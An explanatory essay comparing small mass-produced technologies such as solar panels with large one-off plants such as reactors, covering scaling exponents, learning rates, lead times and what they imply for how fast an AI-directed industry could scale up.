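# Small Mass-Produced Technologies versus Large One-Off Plants as Routes to Fast Industrial Scale-Up

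## What granular and lumpy technologies are, and why the difference matters for speed

Industry can add capacity by making more copies of a small product, such as a solar panel or battery cell, or by building another large plant, such as a nuclear station, aluminium smelter or chip factory. Energy researchers call solar panels and battery cells granular technologies, and nuclear stations and smelters lumpy ones. The terms are used mostly in work on climate policy, where governments want low-carbon equipment in place within a decade or two and some kinds of equipment spread much faster than others. The distinction also matters in the debate over how quickly an industry that AI systems design and manage could expand.

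### Unit size and unit cost

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) place energy technologies on a scale from granular to lumpy, using two measures. Unit size is the capacity of one indivisible unit in megawatts, and unit cost is the total price of that unit in dollars. A plant with a low cost per watt can therefore still be lumpy. A granular technology has small, low-cost, near-identical units, and it grows when people add more of them. A lumpy technology has a few large, costly units that cannot usefully be divided, and its makers tend to expand it by making each unit bigger. The paper uses unit size and unit cost interchangeably because they are closely correlated. One accounts for 84 or 97 percent of the variation in the other, depending on whether the technologies supply energy or use it.

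Four ways of generating electricity show how long the scale is. The sizes below are typical and the costs are only rough.

| One unit | Unit size | Rough cost of one unit | Units in 1,200 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 400 watts | under $200 | 3,000,000 |
| Onshore wind turbine | 5 megawatts | $5–8 million | 240 |
| Gas-fired power plant | 400 megawatts | $0.4–1 billion | 3 |
| Large nuclear reactor | 1,200 megawatts | several billion dollars or more | 1 |

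Technologies fall on a continuum from granular to lumpy, and their names can mislead about where they sit on it. A small modular reactor (SMR) is a design of up to about 300 megawatts that its makers mean to build largely in a factory. It is small only compared with other reactors, since a 300-megawatt SMR has the capacity of 750,000 solar panels. Lumpy technologies also don't have to look like power stations. IIASA (2020), the Austrian research institute where much of this work took place, lists whole-building retrofits as lumpy, along with carbon capture and high-speed transit, and classes heat pumps, electric bikes and smart thermostats as granular. The prices explain why. The Next Web (2021) compares a £150 thermostat with a £50,000 retrofit of a whole home.

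People often confuse the unit with the project. A solar farm may cover several square kilometres and cost as much as a gas plant, but its unit is still the panel, and a builder who stops halfway has half a solar farm that works. People also confuse the product with the factory, which matters more here. A panel is granular, but somebody first has to build the large, costly factory that makes it. Chips are the extreme case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in 2024. These chips are as close to identical small units as industry gets, but they are made in some of the lumpiest factories in the world.

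### Power, energy and the cost of a plant

Comparisons between small and large power sources are easy to get wrong because the headline figure for a power source is its maximum rate of output, measured in watts. The amount of energy delivered is measured in watt-hours. A 400-watt panel in full sun for one hour delivers 400 watt-hours. Describing a battery takes both numbers. A home battery that holds 13 kilowatt-hours and delivers at most 5 kilowatts can run at full output for a little over two and a half hours.

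The Next Web first compares a million 1-kilowatt solar panels with one 1-gigawatt reactor. The two have the same rated capacity but produce different amounts of energy because their capacity factors (average output as a share of maximum rated output) differ. A reactor that runs well averages about 90 percent over a year, and a solar farm in a sunny place about 25 percent. The reactor therefore delivers 7.9 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and the panels 2.2. Matching the reactor's annual output would take about 3.6 million panels, along with storage or other plants to supply power at night.

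Construction costs are conventionally quoted as overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the builder finished the plant in one night. This makes designs comparable but hides the cost of building slowly. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $6 billion, the builder spends the money evenly, and interest runs at 7 percent. The same reactor then costs about $7.1 billion if it takes five years to build and about $8.6 billion if it takes ten.

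Cost figures also depend on which copy of a plant they describe. A first-of-a-kind plant is the first built to its design, before suppliers and crews have learned from experience. An nth-of-a-kind plant is a later copy, built after they have. Developers of new designs usually quote the nth-of-a-kind cost, while critics tend to cite the cost of the first plant, so their figures may differ widely even when both are correct. Granular technologies reach their nth-of-a-kind cost early, since a factory may produce its thousandth unit in its first week, whereas the tenth unit of a reactor design may be decades away or may never be built.

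### The three parts of lead time

Lead time is the time from the decision to build until the first useful output, but neither point is precisely defined. For a chip factory, Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips, many of them faulty, and production at full capacity. Published lead times for the same plant may therefore cover different periods. It helps to split the total into the time spent making the unit, building the factory that makes it, and siting and connecting the unit.

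Making the unit is often quick. The best collection of figures is in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose series examines how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He estimates that most manufacturing takes one to three weeks from start to finish, an advanced chip about 90 days, and the assembly of an airliner's frame nine to twelve months. For a lumpy technology, making the unit is the construction project itself. According to Epoch AI, the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

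Building a factory takes longer than making its products. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a construction time of one to two years for most factories and cites Tesla's Shanghai car plant, built in 168 days, as current best practice. Specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, and that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five, including permits and preparation.

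Siting and connecting covers land, permits, and the roads or wires a finished unit needs to be useful. In the United States, reviews under the main federal environmental law averaged around 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to matter less under current politics. New generators also wait in an interconnection queue, the list of projects that a grid operator has yet to study and approve. Small units need siting and connecting too. Wilson and colleagues give the example of the car, which is fairly granular but spread slowly because it required a new road system and new habits.

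Knowledge at Wharton's *AI's Supply Chain Problem* puts the lead time for large power transformers at roughly two and a half years, while Binder puts fabrication at three months. Customers spend nearly all the remaining time waiting in an order queue, which exists because there are too few transformer factories. More factories would therefore help a customer at the back of the queue much more than faster work on each transformer.

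The speed of a granular technology depends heavily on whether its factories already exist. Matching the yearly energy of a 1,200-megawatt reactor takes about 10.8 million panels, at the capacity factors above. A factory with a yearly output of 5 gigawatts makes that many in a little over ten months. If the factory has yet to be built, that adds a year or two. The panels then need sites and power lines. They may still be ready before the reactor, but their lead would be years smaller than the time needed for one panel suggests.

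Lead time matters most when an industry is trying to multiply itself. In a simple model from Binder, each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, all of it reinvested, and each new unit takes a time *L* to start working. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a*·e^(−*gL*). If *a* is 1 a year, capital doubles in about eight months with no delay and in about 31 months with a five-year delay. Making the capital twice as productive halves the doubling time to about four months if there is no delay, but shortens it by only a quarter, to about 24 months, if the delay is five years. When delays are long, shortening them speeds up growth much more than making machines cheaper or better does.

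### The dispute over AI and physical industry

Suppose AI systems come to do most of the design, planning and management of production, and perhaps run the machines as well. How fast could this AI-directed industry add to its own power? In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future course of AI, describes the end point as AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, so that they can keep growing without any human labour. One side of the dispute over speed thinks every item on that list would take years to build.

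Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the lead time, because the buyer moves from renting chips to ordering them, then to building data centres and power plants, and eventually to building chip factories. On mid-2025 trends, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times push it to about 2035. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer with more than three years' experience of putting AI into chip factories estimates that chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year instead of 7, even if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed and humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. That estimate covers only the next two to three years, though, when few new factories could open under anyone's assumptions. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How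 Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, treat factory construction and component supply as the main limits on the pace of robot production once the software works. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises many forecasts for jumping from automated research to engineering on the scale of stars without covering the construction in between.

The reply has two versions, which people often confuse. In the milder one, plants stay large but take less time to build. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output in well under two years with today's production methods, even with construction delays included. He estimates in Part 1 that robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months.

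A stronger version of the argument is that a capable designer would not build such plants at all where small units could do the job. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* applies this to energy. Binder sets nuclear fission aside because it needs large facilities "whose long construction times would impose substantial lags", and sketches a solar power system whose parts last one year instead of the usual twenty-five. Much of a present-day panel's mass is there to survive decades of weather, which is wasted in an economy that will outgrow the panel within months. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast with Binder, lists cheap, disposable infrastructure among its topics for the same reason. An engineer commenting under Part 3 proposes shrinking the machines themselves. He argues that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, with exceptions such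 as ovens and electric motors, and roughly estimates that a miniature economy of this kind could double in about five weeks.

The stronger reply works only if substitutes exist. Wilson and colleagues find the evidence clearest for electricity, where panels, batteries and flexible demand can replace central power stations. They know of no granular substitute for making steel and cement or for long-distance flights. Some apparent substitutes also deliver less than they seem to. A solar lantern counts as access to electricity, just as a grid connection does, but it does much less for a household.

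The factories that make the small units must also be built quickly. The 168 days in Shanghai are encouraging, but a car plant with established suppliers is an easy case, and Binder's fast scenario removes all regulatory time and doesn't count time spent waiting in order queues. The scenario still includes some physical minimums, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs months to reduce its rate of faulty chips.

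No essential step may stay large, or it will delay the whole chain. This looks like the hardest condition to meet. Solar farms need transmission lines, for example, and robots and power electronics need chips. Binder grants in Part 4 that chips, robots and vehicles, which have long supply chains, could plausibly hold growth back more than energy does. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he tells a reader that chips are a small share of all physical capital, so an economy can make up for their long lead times by building a bigger chip industry. The reader doubts that money can do this in such a complex sector. Another reader asks whether the problem is limited to the most advanced chips, which depend on extreme-ultraviolet printing machines that are hard to produce in greater numbers, while older chips might be much easier to scale up.

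## Two ways to lower cost, larger units or more units

A manufacturer can lower the cost of capacity by making each unit larger or by making more units of the same size. Larger units cost less per unit of capacity, an effect called economies of unit scale. Identical units get cheaper as the manufacturer makes more of them, an effect called economies of numbers. Both savings follow fairly simple formulas, so it is possible to estimate when many small units become cheaper than one large plant, but the estimate depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows very precisely.

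### The six-tenths rule

Engineers often estimate the cost of a plant they haven't built from the cost of one they have. If a plant of capacity *K*₀ cost *C*₀, a similar plant of capacity *K* should cost

*C* = *C*₀(*K*/*K*₀)^*a*

The power *a* is the scaling exponent. A larger plant costs less per unit of capacity if *a* is below 1, and the same per unit if *a* is 1. Chemical engineers often assume a value near 0.6, a habit that goes back at least to a 1947 magazine article by Roger Williams Jr. At 0.6, doubling a plant's capacity multiplies its cost by 1.52, so each unit of capacity costs 24 percent less. A plant ten times larger costs about four times as much, or 60 percent less per unit of capacity.

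The usual explanation is that a tank's capacity depends on its volume, while its cost depends mostly on the area of steel around it. Olsson and Barquet (2021), in *The bigger the better?*, give the example of a steel cube. A cube with one-metre sides needs 6 square metres of steel to enclose 1 cubic metre. A cube with six-metre sides needs 216 square metres to enclose 216 cubic metres, a sixth as much steel per cubic metre. Surface area grows with the square of length and volume with the cube, so surface area grows as volume to the power of two-thirds.

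Some measurements agree well with the two-thirds exponent. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) cites a 1974 finding by Gold that doubling a blast furnace's capacity raises its cost by 60 percent, which implies an exponent of 0.68. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* also reports that actual fabrication costs support the two-thirds figure.

In a 2012 paper, Eric Dahlgren and Klaus Lackner, engineers at Columbia University, questioned whether such a simple explanation accounts for the rule. One difficulty is that it assumes walls of the same thickness at every size, but a wall that holds gas under pressure has to thicken in proportion to the vessel's radius. The amount of steel then grows with the cube of the radius, as the volume does, so a large pressure vessel needs as much steel per cubic metre as a small one. If the large vessel is still cheaper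 per cubic metre, the saving must come from something else.

Some very small machines cost far less per unit of capacity than large ones. Dahlgren and Leung (2015), in *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions*, compare a car engine with a fuel-burning power station. Both turn chemical energy into mechanical work and can be similarly efficient, but the engine costs almost a hundred times less per kilowatt. If cost scaled with capacity to the power of 0.6, a 100-kilowatt engine would cost about 30 times more per kilowatt than a 500-megawatt station, which has 5,000 times its capacity.

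This comparison makes the engine look too good, because it doesn't last nearly as long as the station. A car that covers 200,000 kilometres at an average of 40 kilometres an hour has run for 5,000 hours, or about seven months nonstop. Running a generator for 25 years would take about 44 such engines, one after another. At a hundredth of the station's price each, all 44 would still cost less than half as much as the station, although the buyer would also need generators, controls and people or machines to swap the engines.

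Much of the saving from size probably comes from labour and purchasing. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, list bulk discounts and better use of workers and equipment alongside geometry. Because these causes are hard to separate, they estimate exponents from historical costs rather than deriving them from shapes. NAOCON's *Diseconomies of Scale* adds that connecting one large piece of electrical equipment may take no longer than connecting a small one, and that a single camp can serve the whole construction crew. Automation can shrink these labour savings without affecting the saving that comes from a tank's geometry.

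### Why the gains from size run out

The exponent tends to rise as plants grow. According to AIChE's *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering*, a whole plant's exponent is the average of its components' exponents, weighted by cost. Suppose 80 percent of a small plant's cost goes on parts with an exponent of 0.5, and the other 20 percent on parts whose cost rises in proportion to capacity. The plant's exponent is 0.6. In a plant 100 times larger, the second group accounts for 71 percent of the cost, and the exponent is 0.86. For the same reason, the formula in Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000) depends on how far apart the two plant sizes are.

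Larger units also require more work outside the factory. A machine that fits on a truck can leave the factory finished and tested. A larger one has to travel in parts, which crews assemble outdoors, often on a site where they have never worked before. Materials also limit unit size, because thicker walls are harder to forge and weld, and long moving parts have to carry more of their own weight. Pratama and colleagues list structural limits, material strength and supply chains among the constraints on unit size.

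They also estimate the cost of enlarging units too quickly. In their model, larger units save money only if the industry enlarges them no faster than it gains experience by building them. For coal plants, they put the cost penalty at 39 percent. The largest size an industry can build economically has risen over time, so a limit in one decade may not hold in the next.

A large unit also needs more backup, because all of its capacity can fail at once. If a factory must have 100 megawatts 99.9 percent of the time, and any generator works 90 percent of the time whatever its size, the factory needs three 100-megawatt generators, which gives it 200 megawatts of spare capacity. With 10-megawatt generators it needs sixteen, or 60 megawatts of spare capacity, and with 1-megawatt generators it needs only about 24 megawatts of spare capacity. The difference is smaller on a large grid, where many power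 stations back one another up, but the operator still has to cover the sudden loss of the largest unit. These figures also hold only if generators fail independently, and identical units can share a design fault and fail together.

Coal power shows how modest the gains from size can be in practice. The average new unit grew from 14.5 megawatts in 1913 to 467 megawatts in 2000, according to Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*. At an exponent of 0.6, this 32-fold increase should have cut the cost per kilowatt by 75 percent, but the cost fell by only 24 percent. An exponent of 0.85, the middle of the published estimates that Healey collected, would give a fall of 41 percent. Other costs presumably rose over the period, for instance because of stricter pollution rules.

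By the 1970s some observers suspected that the savings from scale in the American electricity industry were nearly exhausted. Huettner and Landon (1978) pointed to plant costs that rose with size. They criticised earlier research for sampling only plants below 400 megawatts, which couldn't have revealed a limit at larger sizes.

Nuclear power has the widest range of estimates. The exponents in Healey's collection run from 0.25, which means a huge saving from size, to about 1.15, which means that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026), larger reactors often became more complex and more expensive in the United States and Europe, while South Korea and China lowered costs with large reactors by standardising them and building them in series. Large plants can therefore benefit from repetition too, and a fair comparison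 with small units has to allow for that.

### Wright's law and the break-even point

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright showed that the labour needed for each airframe fell as a factory's total output grew. Researchers have since applied the same pattern, now called Wright's law, to the cost of many products. If the first unit costs *c*₁, the *n*th costs

*c*ₙ = *c*₁*n*^(−*b*)

The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production, and it equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32. The second unit costs 20 percent less than the first, and the two-millionth costs 20 percent less than the one-millionth. Progress therefore looks fast at first and slows as each doubling takes more units.

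Wright counted the number of aircraft built. Healey traces a change in energy research to the late 1970s, when solar researchers began counting cumulative megawatts instead. This made little difference for solar panels, whose size hardly changed. But power stations were getting larger as their cumulative megawatts rose, so savings from size can look like savings from learning. A de-scaled learning rate avoids this by counting units and removing the effect of their size.

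Wright's law and the scaling rule together give a break-even point. Suppose *N* small units replace one large plant, each with 1/*N* of its capacity. Under the scaling rule the first small unit costs *N*^(−*a*) times as much as the plant, so its cost per unit of capacity is *N*^(1−*a*) times as high. By the time the factory has made *n* of them, learning has reduced this to

relative cost = *N*^(1−*a*) · *n*^(−*b*)

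If 1,000 small units match the capacity of one large plant and the scaling exponent is 0.6, the first unit costs 15.8 times as much per unit of capacity as the plant. With a 20 percent learning rate, the thousandth unit still costs 1.7 times as much. Small units reach cost parity at *n* = *N*^((1−*a*)/*b*), which is about 5,300 units or 5.3 plants' worth of production, provided that large plants don't get any cheaper. If large plants have a 5 percent learning rate, parity comes after about nine plants' worth.

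At an exponent of 0.6, a learning rate of 24 percent matches economies of unit scale, since doubling the size of a unit and doubling the number of units then reduce cost per kilowatt by the same percentage. Small units reach cost parity with a large plant once their combined capacity equals the plant's, however finely the builder divides it. Finer division delays parity if the learning rate is below 24 percent and brings it forward if the rate is higher. Pratama and colleagues illustrate the matching case with a technology that starts at $100 per kilowatt. Building a thousand 1-megawatt units lowers the cost to about $6, as does building eight 125-megawatt units.

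The result is extremely sensitive to both numbers. The table shows how much production it takes for small units to match large plants whose cost doesn't fall with experience, again with 1,000 small units to one plant.

| Learning rate of small units | Plants' worth to parity, exponent 0.6 | Plants' worth to parity, exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 78,000 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 131 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 0.07 |
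| 25% | 0.8 | 0.03 |

At an exponent of 0.6, a reachable target becomes remote if the learning rate falls from 20 to 15 percent. At an exponent of 0.8, close to what Pratama and colleagues find for coal plants, small units become competitive almost immediately with a learning rate of 15 percent or more. Published estimates of the exponent often differ by more than 0.2 for the same technology, so the formula is more useful for identifying what matters than for forecasting.

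The latest unit also reaches cost parity well before buyers have recovered the extra cost of the earlier ones. In the main example, the first 1,000 units cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant. Total spending on small units equals total spending on large plants only after about 18 plants' worth of capacity has been built. Early customers, investors or governments have to cover the difference until then.

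The calculation assumes that production starts from nothing, but a product borrowed from another industry has a large head start because that industry has already paid to learn how to make it cheaply. Supercomputers are the best-known case. Columbia Business School's *Building Small* (2012) reports that supercomputer makers built increasingly powerful specialised machines until the mid-1990s, when it became cheaper to use mass-produced processors and memory from personal computers.

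A bigger weakness is the assumption that the exponent holds over a thousandfold change in size. A very small plant is rarely a scaled-down version of a large one. Olsson and Barquet remark that nobody would build a 15-kilowatt coal power station, so nobody knows what it would cost. The practical small alternatives, such as engines and solar panels, work on different principles, so the formula can't give their starting cost.

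### The argument for small units in 2013

In *Small Modular Infrastructure*, Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013) made the most ambitious argument for economies of numbers. They expected automation, communication and better manufacturing to cause a "dramatic reversal" of the preference for large units in transport, electricity and raw material processing. Their argument covers the cost of building and running the equipment, and the value of flexibility.

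They conclude that learning in mass production generally lowers building costs as much as using larger units does. If so, building costs alone give a company little reason to switch, and the case for switching depends on running costs and flexibility.

They used American power generation as a case study for running costs, and concluded that the main operating advantage of large units is that they need less labour. OMEP's *5 Key Advantages of Modular Manufacturing*, which summarises the paper, explains that one driver can move 100 tons in a large dump truck, while ten smaller trucks need ten drivers. Self-driving trucks would remove most of this advantage. Dahlgren and Leung report the statistical result behind the argument, which is that unit size had no significant effect on operating cost across four generating technologies once labour was taken out.

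This evidence is useful, but it covers only equipment that power companies had chosen to run. A finding of no significant effect among commercial power plants doesn't show that a plant a thousand times smaller would run as cheaply. Dahlgren and Leung accept that large units can lose less energy to friction and escaping heat, although they doubt that this always matters much. They also assume that all the small units stand on one site, so that security, administration and deliveries cost the same as for a large plant. These costs would rise if the units were spread out. Pollution control would also add to the cost of using small units, since Olsson and Barquet note that advanced filters cost less at one 1,000-megawatt coal station than at ten 100-megawatt stations.

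Flexibility is the third part of the argument. A company can put small units where it needs them, switch some off when demand falls, and delay buying more until it knows it needs them. According to OMEP, the paper estimates that building in five modules saves 30 to 35 percent of equipment costs when demand is hard to forecast. The saving rises above 40 percent if the modules also arrive 30 percent sooner.

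The value of waiting has a long history in the theory of plant size. In a lecture for MIT, de Neufville explains an analysis by Manne that grew out of the construction of steel plants in India. A larger plant captures economies of unit scale but stands partly idle until demand catches up, and the owner pays for the idle part in advance. If demand grows by the same amount every year and each plant covers *x* years of growth, then in the simplest version the best choice satisfies

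*a* = *rx*/(e^(*rx*) − 1)

where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the money could earn elsewhere. At an exponent of 0.7, raising the discount rate from 10 to 15 percent shortens the best interval from about seven years to a little over four. De Neufville's rule of thumb is five to ten years of growth, with learning and uncertain demand both favouring smaller plants.

Under this formula, rapid growth makes the best plant larger, but a high discount rate makes it smaller. If capital earned 100 percent a year, as it might in an industry that is rapidly multiplying itself, the best plant at an exponent of 0.6 would cover about 11 months of growth, compared with nine and a half years at a discount rate of 10 percent. But 11 months of growth in such an industry could still mean enormous capacity. The formula also leaves out lead time, which would be a serious disadvantage for any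 plant that took years to build.

Dahlgren and Leung model both the short lead time and the short life of mass-produced equipment. They compare a plant that takes five years to build and lasts 25 years with small units that arrive in under four months and last two and a half years. If a company counts only the discounted cost of replacing the units, it can afford to pay 24 percent as much for them per unit of capacity as for the large plant. That rises to 50 percent when the model includes earlier revenue and the freedom to wait for a good moment to reinvest. Dahlgren and Leung chose the inputs mainly for illustration, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

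Reaching half the large plant's cost is still hard. In the earlier example, with a 20 percent learning rate, it takes about 46 plants' worth of units, compared with 5.3 to match the large plant's cost. But cumulative production grows quickly when units are short-lived, because customers keep replacing them. Keeping five plants' worth of capacity running for 25 years would take 50 plants' worth of units.

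### How the prediction has fared

Solar power is the clearest success for the 2013 argument. Olsson and Barquet report that solar and wind made up two-thirds of new generating capacity worldwide in 2019, and they attribute the falling cost of solar panels to mass production of small units. But the industry also found economies of scale in larger projects. The Columbia press release had pictured panels on utility poles, but Noor Abu Dhabi, a solar park in the United Arab Emirates, has 3.2 million panels on one site.

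Pratama and colleagues find that doubling the size of a solar project cuts its cost per kilowatt by 21.5 percent, almost the same as the 22.1 percent reduction from doubling the number of panels ever installed. The panels account for 18 to 50 percent of the total cost, and much of the rest goes on equipment and infrastructure that a larger project can share among more panels. Solar therefore supports the prediction about small units more than it supports the idea that production would spread out.

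Their estimates also allow a direct test of the claim that learning matches size. For coal plants, doubling the number of units cuts costs by 14.1 percent and doubling unit size cuts them by 13.5 percent, so the two effects are nearly equal. For onshore wind, doubling unit size cuts costs by 13.5 percent but doubling the number of units cuts them by only 4.7 percent, and turbines have grown accordingly. "Generally matched" therefore looks too strong as a summary. Even the coal figures come from large plants, and nobody has tried to mass-produce small ones in the thousands.

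The prediction has been least accurate for raw-material processing, one of the three sectors that Dahlgren and colleagues singled out. According to Chemical Engineering, all available data suggest that processing plants are still getting larger. One reason may be that automation helps both routes. It removes the extra labour cost of running many small units, but it also lowers the labour cost of a large plant, and robots that can build well outdoors would make site work cheaper too. If AI systems could do all this labour, large plants would lose an advantage in operation and small units would lose one in construction. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and Dahlgren and colleagues considered mainly the first in their 2013 argument.

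Some buyers now choose smaller units for speed even when they cost more. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* describes AI companies turning to small gas turbines derived from jet engines instead of the standard combined-cycle plants, which reuse waste heat to generate more power. The small turbines can be more expensive, but these companies care most about getting electricity quickly. They plan to spend trillions of dollars on computing equipment, so they are much less concerned about a higher price for power than about leaving that equipment idle.

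## Whether smaller units learn and spread faster

Among the energy technologies researchers have compared, those with smaller units tend to get cheaper faster and spread faster. The tendency is weak, though. Size accounts for only a fifth to a third of the differences between technologies, and some of that may come from simpler designs and more standard products instead. How much of the effect is due to size itself matters a good deal, because a change of five percentage points in the learning rate can move the break-even point between small units and a large plant more than tenfold.

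### The correlation with size

Wilson and colleagues plotted nine characteristics of energy technologies against unit size or unit cost. They measured spread as the time a technology takes to grow from 1 to 50 percent of its market. Technologies with cheaper units tend to take less time, and unit cost accounts for 22 percent of the variation (R² = 0.22). For learning rates, R² is 0.33. The significance levels imply samples of about 35 technologies for spread and 31 for learning. Size predicts some other characteristics much better, with an R² of 0.80 for how long a unit lasts and 0.77 for the number of parts in an energy-using device.

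Low prices help a technology spread because buyers can pay without specialised finance and give up less to try it. Wilson and colleagues cite Mansfield's 1968 finding that new industrial processes spread faster when they needed smaller investments and were expected to be more profitable. But market share is a poor measure of industrial growth. A smart thermostat could reach half of all homes in a few years while adding almost nothing to a country's manufacturing capacity. Easy finance also matters more to households than to a company that can already afford a large plant.

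Savings from larger units inflate the conventional learning rate. Suppose an industry builds 100 plants of 100 megawatts each and then 100 plants of 300 megawatts each. Nobody learns anything, but with a scaling exponent of 0.6, the larger plants cost 36 percent less per kilowatt. Cumulative capacity grows from 10,000 to 40,000 megawatts, which is two doublings, so the conventional learning rate is about 20 percent. A de-scaled rate excludes the saving from size and is measured over the single doubling in the number of plants, so it is correctly zero.

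This makes the de-scaled rate a fairer test of whether repetition works better for small units. Wilson and colleagues find that the correlation still holds with this rate, again with an R² of 0.33, but the sample shrinks to about 15 technologies. If size made no difference, a fit this good would arise by chance about one time in 40, compared with one in 1,400 for the conventional rate.

Even the fairer test depends on an estimate of the scaling exponent, and published estimates vary widely. If the exponent in the example were 0.85, size would explain a saving of only 15 percent, and the same costs would imply a de-scaled learning rate of 24 percent.

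The de-scaling correction also removes savings from larger units but not from larger factories. According to research that Wilson and colleagues cite, larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970, and larger factories explain over a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012. De-scaling would remove the savings from larger plants from coal's learning rate but leave the savings from larger factories in solar's, so it probably favours small units somewhat in the comparison.

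Several technologies don't fit the pattern. Cars, which needed new roads, spread more slowly than any other technology in the sample. Nuclear power and flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station exhaust, have negative learning rates: they became more expensive with experience. Both still spread with strong government support, so falling costs aren't always necessary for a technology to spread.

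Wilson and colleagues also attach conditions to their conclusion, and co-author Nuno Bento said in IIASA's announcement of the paper that smaller innovations "are not a panacea". Small units need a standard design, access to infrastructure, and some way to coordinate large numbers of them. The time and effort each purchase takes can add up to a great deal over a million purchases, unless somebody buys in bulk. A high learning rate for small units also doesn't help in industries such as steel and cement, where no small unit can do the job.

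### What six percentage points are worth

In *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020) also tested whether smaller units learn faster, using published learning rates for 41 technologies. On average, the learning rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for every tenfold fall in unit size. Their fitted line gives a rate above 17 percent for units under 10 kilowatts and below 11 percent for units over 100 megawatts.

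This six-point difference compounds with each doubling of capacity. Growth from 1 megawatt to 1 terawatt, a millionfold increase, takes about 20 doublings. At a learning rate of 17 percent, cost falls to 2.4 percent of its starting level. At 11 percent, it falls to 9.7 percent, four times as much. Sweerts and colleagues calculate that the total investment needed to reach a terawatt would be more than three times as high at the lower rate.

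The calculation assumes that both technologies start at 1 megawatt and at the same cost. But the first unit of a 1,000-megawatt reactor is only ten doublings away from a terawatt, so at a learning rate of 11 percent its cost would fall to 31 percent of the starting level. Economies of unit scale may also make the first large unit much cheaper per kilowatt than the first small one. The fourfold difference therefore illustrates how much learning rates matter, but it isn't a forecast of the eventual cost gap between the two kinds of technology.

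The fitted line also predicts the learning rates of individual technologies poorly. Its R² is only 0.22, and individual rates range from −2 percent for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39 percent for central air conditioners. The spread of the data implies that a prediction based on unit size would typically be off by about eight percentage points, more than the six-point difference between small and large units.

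Sweerts and colleagues wrote cautiously that unit size "might be related" to cost reductions. The United Nations climate panel, the IPCC, reuses their data in a figure, *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, and states without qualification in the caption that learning from small-scale technologies outperforms learning from larger ones. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) lists faster deployment and learning among the advantages of small units, citing the 2020 paper. These claims come from two studies published in the same year, whose data probably overlap, so their repetition is not a growing body of evidence.

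### Whether small size is the cause

The 41 technologies fall into three categories that differ in much more than size.

| Category | Technologies | Average learning rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, such as appliances, vehicles and heating | 18 | 20% | 6% to 39% |
| Energy storage, such as batteries and fuel cells | 11 | 14% | −2% to 30% |
| Energy supply, such as power stations and solar panels | 12 | 10% | 3% to 23% |

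Appliances are small and power stations are large, so a line through all 41 points would slope downwards even if size made no difference within any category. Category alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in learning rates, about as much as unit size does, judging by the averages and error margins that Sweerts and colleagues report. They also fitted a separate curve to each category and cite the results as a reason to question comparisons across categories. The overall trend may therefore partly reflect the difference between consumer goods and power stations.

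Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, reviewed published learning rates and found that the uncertainty is often as large as the rate itself. For equipment that makes hydrogen from natural gas, one estimate is 27 percent and another, which adjusts for plant size, is 11 percent, give or take 6. The two use different cost measures, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. Sweerts and colleagues had to compare rates from studies that differ in ways like this. The usual formula also counts savings from research spending or other industries as if they came from production. Solar panels, for instance, benefited greatly from advances in semiconductor electronics.

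The absence of failed products from the data may also bias the comparison. Researchers need several doublings of production to estimate a learning rate, so the data include only technologies that people kept buying. A gadget that failed after a few thousand sales leaves little trace, while a failed reactor programme leaves years of public accounts. If small failures are more likely to disappear from the record, small technologies will look better than they are. The measure of spread has the same weakness because it leaves out products that never reached half their market.

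Market size could be another hidden cause, since makers of popular products can afford more research and larger factories. Sweerts and colleagues found little or no relation between a technology's learning rate and its total installed capacity, which counts against this explanation. But this is not a strong test, because gigawatts are a poor measure of market size for products like refrigerators.

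There are still good reasons to think that small size helps. A manufacturer of small units can try a new design sooner and drop a bad one at little cost. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that testing a new idea in a nuclear plant can take a decade, because that is how long it can take to get from the initial feasibility study to start-up.

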